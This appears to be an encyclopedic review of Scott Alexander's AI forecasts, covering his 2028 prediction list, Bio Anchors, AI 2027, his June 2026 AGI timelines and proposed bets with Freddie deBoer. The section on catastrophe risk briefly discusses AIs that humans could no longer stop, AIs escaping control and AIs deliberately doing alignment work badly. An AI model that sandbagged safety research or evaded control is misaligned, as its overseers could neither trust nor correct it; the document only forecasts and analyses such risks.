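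The forecast about jobs was easier to check. Alexander wrote that technological unemployment would remain a subject of academic debate, with no obvious sign that it was happening on a large scale. McCluskey gave a 70% chance to a recession that pushed US unemployment above 6%, and expected about half of the people who discussed its causes to blame technology. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, but the cause was the pandemic. By January 2023 the rate had fallen to 3.4%, the lowest in more than fifty years. McCluskey wrote that he had been "very wrong" about the causes. Alexander was right, and his forecast could have failed. But he had also written that everyone would tell him he was wrong, and that they would be misreading other things as signs of technological unemployment. He could have used that sentence to dismiss mixed evidence.

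### The 2023 forecasts for 2028

When Alexander graded the first list in February 2023, he made a second one for 2028 with far more about AI. McCluskey again published competing probabilities. More than a year remains, so the last column of this table is provisional.

| Forecast for 2028 | Alexander | McCluskey | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI directly causes a visible change in a big economic indicator | 15% | 12% or 20% | Open |
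| AI makes a short cartoon clip roughly to order | 40% | 75% | Apparently met |
| AI makes a film to order, equal to big-budget films | 2% | 6% | Open |
| 350,000 Americans talk at least weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion | 33% | 40% | Open, but likely |
| 350,000 Americans talk at least monthly to an AI advertised as a therapist or coach | 5% | 6% | Open |
| AI learns arbitrary computer games to human level, with unlimited practice | 25% | 35% | Open |
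| AI plays new games about as well as a human beginner, without that practice | 10% | 30% | Open |
| Marcus can still find ridiculous errors in the best language models | 30% | 25% | Open |

The forecast about a cartoon clip is the closest to being settled. Alexander asked only for something that "kind of resembles what you want". OpenAI's Sora, released to the public in December 2024, makes short clips in many styles from a written description. That seems to be enough, so his 40% now looks too cautious. A film of big-budget quality is a far harder target. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's mid-year review of predictions for that year, found video only "roughly on track", while progress in mathematics was well ahead of its author's expectations.

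He also gave a 50% chance that a product such as "AI plus an internal scratchpad", a model that could make notes to itself while working, would succeed. This looks like it happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length in text before answering, and other companies followed with similar models. McCluskey had declined to assign a number to this forecast because Alexander's condition, that the product "fulfills the promise" of the idea, seemed too vague.

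The economic item depends heavily on its wording. Alexander named GDP, unemployment and inflation as example indicators and required a "direct effect" of AI, which excluded, for instance, deaths from a pandemic that an AI had designed. McCluskey gave 12% on a strict reading and 20% on a looser one that included interest-rate futures. Neither said whether spending on data centres would count. Such spending raises GDP during construction, before the data centres run any AI, so two honest judges could grade the same year differently.

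The companion and therapist items have very different conditions. The companion item depends on whether users consider the AI a kind of romantic partner, and Alexander said he would accept a company's figures or his own impression that the phenomenon had reached about the required size. Companion apps report millions of users worldwide, including people who aren't American or aren't looking for romance, but his standard of evidence is loose enough that he will probably grade the item true. The therapist item requires the company to advertise the AI as a therapist or coach. McCluskey expected millions of people to use AI in ways that resembled coaching or therapy, but he gave the item only 6% because he thought companies would be careful about what they called it. If he is right, Alexander's 5% could score very well even though millions of people were using AI in these ways.

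Both forecasters also gave probabilities for two versions of the computer-game item. In the 25% version, programmers may spend a few days connecting an existing AI to a randomly chosen game. The AI may then play against itself without limit, and must reach the level of a mediocre human. In the 10% version, it can't practise like this, and must start about as well as a human beginner and improve at a broadly similar rate. McCluskey gave the first version a 40% chance of being too hard to judge, and the second a 45% chance. If those cases are left out, his numbers imply chances of about 58% and 55%.

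Alexander's market on the version without practice, *Will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games at human level*, is on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts. It stood at 57% in December 2025, far above his original 10%. An AI that could do this should normally manage the easier version too, so the market also suggests that his 25% for that version was low.

McCluskey expected more from AI than Alexander did on most of these items, as he had in 2018. He lost the first comparison because he was too optimistic about trucks and cars. Optimism may help him this time, because the second list is mostly about software, which has progressed much faster since 2023 than self-driving vehicles did after 2018. He also gave a 55% chance that AI would become a bigger political issue than abortion, while Alexander gave 20%.

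Alexander's forecast about Marcus grew out of an older argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he wrote that Marcus had failed to provide evidence for his view that purely statistical AI was a dead end, whether or not the view was right. For 2028, Alexander gave a 30% chance that Marcus could still find at least three fairly normal situations in which the most advanced language models fail more than half the time, making errors that a human teenager would not. Tricks that exploit a model's internal quirks don't count. Alexander's Manifold market, *Will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?*, lets somebody else find the examples in Marcus's place. Traders gave it 43% in October 2025.

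Around the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that language models "still aren't reliable". Even if he is right, Alexander's statement could be false, because a model that fails one time in ten is unreliable but would easily pass Alexander's test. A LessWrong post from February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, accused Marcus of citing weaknesses that newer models had already overcome.

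The rules of Alexander's market require questions that an average teenager could "certainly answer", so the judge will also have to decide what a teenager can do. One trader pointed to Marcus's claim that a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for eight discs takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. A patient child might well learn the method, but many teenagers would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

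## When general AI will arrive: his estimates and revisions

Alexander's essays give many dates for the arrival of AGI, most of them other people's. He often explains a forecast and weighs the objections without giving a date of his own. The table separates his own forecasts from the dates he reported or tried out.

| Year he published it | Median or rough range | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2052 | Cotra's, in Bio Anchors |
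| 2022 | About 2065 | Cotra's model with Alexander's changes, which he did not adopt as his view |
| 2022 | 2040s to 2060s | Alexander's own, with no single date |
| April 2025 | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s | Alexander's own, given jointly for him and some colleagues |
| February 2026 | 2030 | John Crox's, from an updated version of a similar model |
| June 2026 | 2034 | Alexander's own |

### Bio Anchors and his verdict in 2022

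Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably need to be about as smart as a person. Alexander explained her method in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI, then worked out when somebody could afford them.

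The human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second. Cotra assumed that a machine would be ten times less efficient and so need 10^16. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. She derived training estimates of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 operations from trends in existing neural networks. The right one depends on whether the AI must typically wait minutes, hours or years to learn how well an action worked. She added three estimates from biology. A human childhood involves about 10^24 operations, and treating the human genome as a set of adjustable parameters gives about 10^33. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41, a figure that counts every animal as a nematode worm because other animals barely affect the total. She weighted the six estimates by how plausible she found them.

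At 2020 prices, 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, while AI companies' budgets grew. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the falling cost meets the rising budget. She gave it a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

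Alexander tried his own assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave more weight to the childhood estimate, cut the most that anyone would spend from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and slowed both economic growth and the fall in computing prices. These changes moved the median to about 2065. He also made one change that pointed to an earlier date, assuming that better algorithms would halve the required computation every 1.5 years, an improvement of about 59% a year compared with Cotra's 26% to 41%. The rate of algorithmic progress later proved to be the most important number in the model, and his estimate was closer to the truth than hers, but his other changes outweighed its effect.

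Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in December 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was no better, because brains and AI programs use computation so differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. His hardware forecast was nearly right, but human-level AI did not arrive by then. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods that would bring AGI well before 2050.

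Alexander gave Cotra's report a lukewarm endorsement. He found it plausible that human inventions usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency, and that researchers tend to find the right methods once they have enough computing power. He therefore gave the report the mock honour of "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". But his own estimate was already roughly an average of the forecasting site Metaculus (the 2040s) and a survey of AI experts (the 2060s), and Cotra's date fell between them. He considered moving towards Yudkowsky's earlier but unspecified date, and left the matter open because he couldn't see what he would do differently. That decision mattered more than his response to Cotra, since almost everyone's estimates soon moved in Yudkowsky's direction.

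### His account of what went wrong

By February 2026 Alexander no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, he traced the main error to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared data from the research group Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were fairly close, but they had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

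A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Alexander described the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, covering that distance takes

12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

Counting from 2020, AGI would take about 22 years with *g* = 3.6, arriving around 2042, and about 12 years with *g* = 10.7, arriving around 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3 times a year to 3, would raise *g* from 3.6 to about 8.3 and cut the wait to 13 years, so this correction accounts for most of the difference. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for growth in raw computing power alone, which is a separate quantity. The illustration gives earlier dates than Cotra's 2052 partly because it assumes constant growth, whereas she expected spending to rise more slowly after 2025.

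Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and that algorithms improved faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that warning in his critique, and Alexander credited him with seeing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

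Alexander still defended much of the report. Progress had come largely from more computing power, as Cotra expected, and when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander took this as encouraging for forecasting in general. But 2030 is also a forecast, so he was praising the corrected model for agreeing with current opinion, not with an observed date. A reader in 2020 also could not have known which number to replace.

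A critic on LessWrong thought this defence too generous, and objected to Alexander's argument that the strangest anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the return of Christ at one extreme and the arrival of aliens at the other. Even if the extremes cancelled out, the critic argued, nobody should trust that economist's judgement about the middle. The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred. Since 2024, models have improved by spending more computation on each answer, which the critic considered such a shift. A commenter defended Cotra by saying that this extra computation had brought about two years of progress cheaply but would soon become too expensive to alter the long-run trend.

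The objection about the anchors is persuasive, because a reasonable average doesn't justify the individual anchors behind it. The strength of the objection about paradigms depends on how large a change Yudkowsky had in mind, and he never specified that. He was right about the direction, and Cotra's median looks far too late, but he had declined to publish a distribution that anyone could score.

Alexander's retrospective carefully corrected Cotra's forecast. He admitted that he had at first found its reliance on computing power "deeply unintuitive" and that this approach had held up. He did not revisit his own spreadsheet changes, which had moved the median 13 years in the wrong direction.

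### AI 2027

Alexander's estimate had become much earlier by April 2025, when the AI Futures Project published AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

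Alexander had joined as a part-time volunteer the previous October. He became the scenario's best-known advocate, but he did not produce its dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he wrote that he could take no credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing and publicity. His colleagues wrote on the *AI 2027* website that he had volunteered to rewrite their material in an engaging style, and that "the fun parts of the text are his". He and Kokotajlo presented the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Alexander compared his role to that of a Hollywood actor appearing beside an expert on famine. He then wrote or co-wrote several posts for the group's blog, including one on how quickly AI was becoming able to complete longer tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* he said he would probably do most of his AI writing on the group's blog for a while.

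Alexander did not expect events to move as fast as the AI 2027 scenario. When he introduced it, he called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast, and he later quoted himself as having given that 20% figure at the time. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI 2027*, replying to a remark that almost nobody associated with the project seemed to expect such a fast pace, did not expect it either and gave a median for AGI in the second half of 2028.

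These caveats were public from the first day, but the title gives a year that most of the team thought was too early. A reader who remembers only the title will judge the group's forecast against 2027.

The group's timelines had lengthened by June 2026, when Alexander distinguished its current estimates from "the shorter ones in AI 2027". By August, the group had also produced a newer work, AI 2040. That month, *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, returned to AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it.

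### The numbers of June 2026

Alexander published his fullest forecast in June 2026, in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, after a dispute with someone he thought had misrepresented his views. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as nuclear war.

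His main argument is that AI already knows enough for most such jobs but is held back by confusion, poor awareness of its situation and difficulty acting independently. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. That length has grown exponentially, and if the trend continues, AI will reach human performance near the early end of Alexander's range. General AI could arrive sooner if AI speeds up its own development, a possibility he called one of the biggest blank spots in his model. It could arrive later if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress, or if AI needs a kind of continuous learning that current methods can't provide.

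AGI would not replace workers immediately. Alexander gave separate estimates for the time between its arrival and several later events:

| Event after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
| AI is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
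| AI could produce a century of technological progress in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He also described the course of events he considered most likely, in which AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and economic output then rises almost vertically. A most likely date of 2031 can be consistent with a median of 2034 if a long tail of late possibilities makes the median later. The 25% chance by 2027 is harder to reconcile with 2031. Even if he meant the end of 2027, he was putting 25% of the probability into 18 months, or about 17% a year, and another 25% into the following seven years, or under 4% a year. For 2031 to be the most likely single year, it would need an implausibly large share of that second 25%. He may have meant that the whole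 story was typical, or he may have chosen round numbers without checking the probability distribution they imply. In 2022 he had joked that he never manages to keep the shape of such a distribution in his head.

The forecast is also less independent than its detail suggests. Alexander wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow algorithmic progress, and wants to respect the views of outsiders. In 2022 he relied on Metaculus and the expert survey in much the same way. His median moved roughly two decades earlier largely because he was listening to different forecasters, and they had changed their minds too.

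Grading the forecast will mean deciding what AI can do, which is harder than counting jobs. Readers commenting on the June post were already arguing about whether Anthropic's model Fable met the definition. One thought it did, and another complained that it still got stuck in loops and wrote meaningless code.

### Whether he changed his mind

In a footnote to the June post, Alexander said he had not changed his mind since AI 2027 and pointed to his earlier statements that his timelines were longer than those of the group's typical member. His estimates for the fast end of the range did stay similar. In 2025 he gave about a 20% chance to the scenario's pace, and a year later he gave a 25% chance to AGI by 2027, which is if anything slightly higher.

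It supports him less well on the median. In April 2025 he said he was among the team members with medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", and in June 2026 his median was 2034. He had never given an exact year before, and the earlier statement concerned the intelligence explosion, which could begin before AI can do 90% of knowledge work. The change is small if his 2025 median was around 2032, but five years if it was 2029. In the same footnote, he also described the AI 2027 timeline as only "slightly faster" than his median, although the two are about seven years apart. A more accurate answer would have been that he always thought the scenario too fast and had since moved his median somewhat later.

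He qualified another claim in the post soon after publishing it. He had written that Epoch's researchers, whom he considered the smartest people with late timelines, seemed to base their case mostly on how slowly the economy would adopt AI. He left that sentence in place but added a note, marked as an edit, saying that somebody from Epoch had told him this was not true and that he would look into it. In the note he neither conceded that he was wrong nor changed his probabilities. Such edits are quicker to make than entries on his Mistakes page, but much harder to find later.

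### The risk of catastrophe

In June 2026, Alexander gave a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate the human population. He assumed that companies would keep working on safety as much as they do now. If they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would give 50%. He gave the lower number because he thinks AI may be able to work out how to align AI before it becomes powerful enough to escape control. Millions of copies, each about as good as a top human researcher, could work on the problem for the equivalent of centuries. He acknowledged that AI might deliberately do this work badly, and that most leading specialists are more pessimistic than he is.

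In his March 2023 essay *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer*, he had put the risk at around 33%. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The older one was a loose overall estimate, which he set beside other people's answers to several different questions. The newer one covers only AIs that want humanity gone. If that doesn't happen, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as a dictatorship, a nuclear war or an engineered disease. Together these make

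0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44,

or a 44% chance of a permanently bad outcome, which is higher than the 2023 figure. Anyone who compares 33% with 20% and concludes that he has become much more optimistic should first decide which outcomes to count. Some of the fall is probably real, because he also uses the 20% as his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for an overall estimate of AI catastrophe.

He was unusually open about how rough his 20% estimate was. He had held it since before he thought an international pause was realistic, and he now gave such a pause a 40% chance. If a pause removed the danger entirely, the estimate should fall to 12%. He kept it at 20% because a pause might only delay the danger, and because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. He also admitted that he might be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

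### Wagers offered in 2026

In February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, publicly offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029. DeBoer wanted to use measurable economic indicators because terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". The economist Arnold Kling quoted this reasoning in *AI and the Economy*.

Freddie deBoer proposed a bet with Alexander that deBoer would lose if any one of 17 conditions failed. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the conditions. Unemployment could not exceed 18%. Real GDP had to be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and the S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above. Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers could not fall by more than 45%, and no occupational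 category in the official statistics could lose half its jobs.

Traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning in February 2026. The limits were wide, but all 17 conditions had to hold. If each had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all of them holding would be only about 60%. The condition on occupational categories worried traders most, because deBoer had not said whether he meant broad groups or narrow occupations such as interpreters and translators. Alexander could have won, without settling much, if one small profession had collapsed while the rest of the economy stayed normal.

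Alexander did not accept those terms. He proposed ten years instead of three, and the two had not agreed on a bet, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer. DeBoer accused AI's promoters of making an extravagant claim and then retreating to a longer period when challenged.

The charge fits Alexander poorly. He had given only about a 20% chance to the pace of AI 2027, in which most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and had said he expected automation to take longer. His June figures were a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that it then takes over half of knowledge work within three years. Together they imply about a 6% chance of that happening by the end of 2030, almost two years after deBoer's deadline. Even a ten-year bet would have ended in early 2036, before the mass automation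 in Alexander's most likely scenario.

A reader made a similar offer under the June post, arguing that if Alexander really believed there was a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, he should bet $1,000 against the reader's $3,000 that knowledge-work employment would be collapsing by the end of that year. Other readers objected that this confused what AI could do with what employers would have it do. Alexander's own estimate of 6% allowed three more years for the jobs to disappear, and even at that probability he would lose about $750 on average. The reader asked him to settle the details by private message, and there is no public sign that he took the bet.
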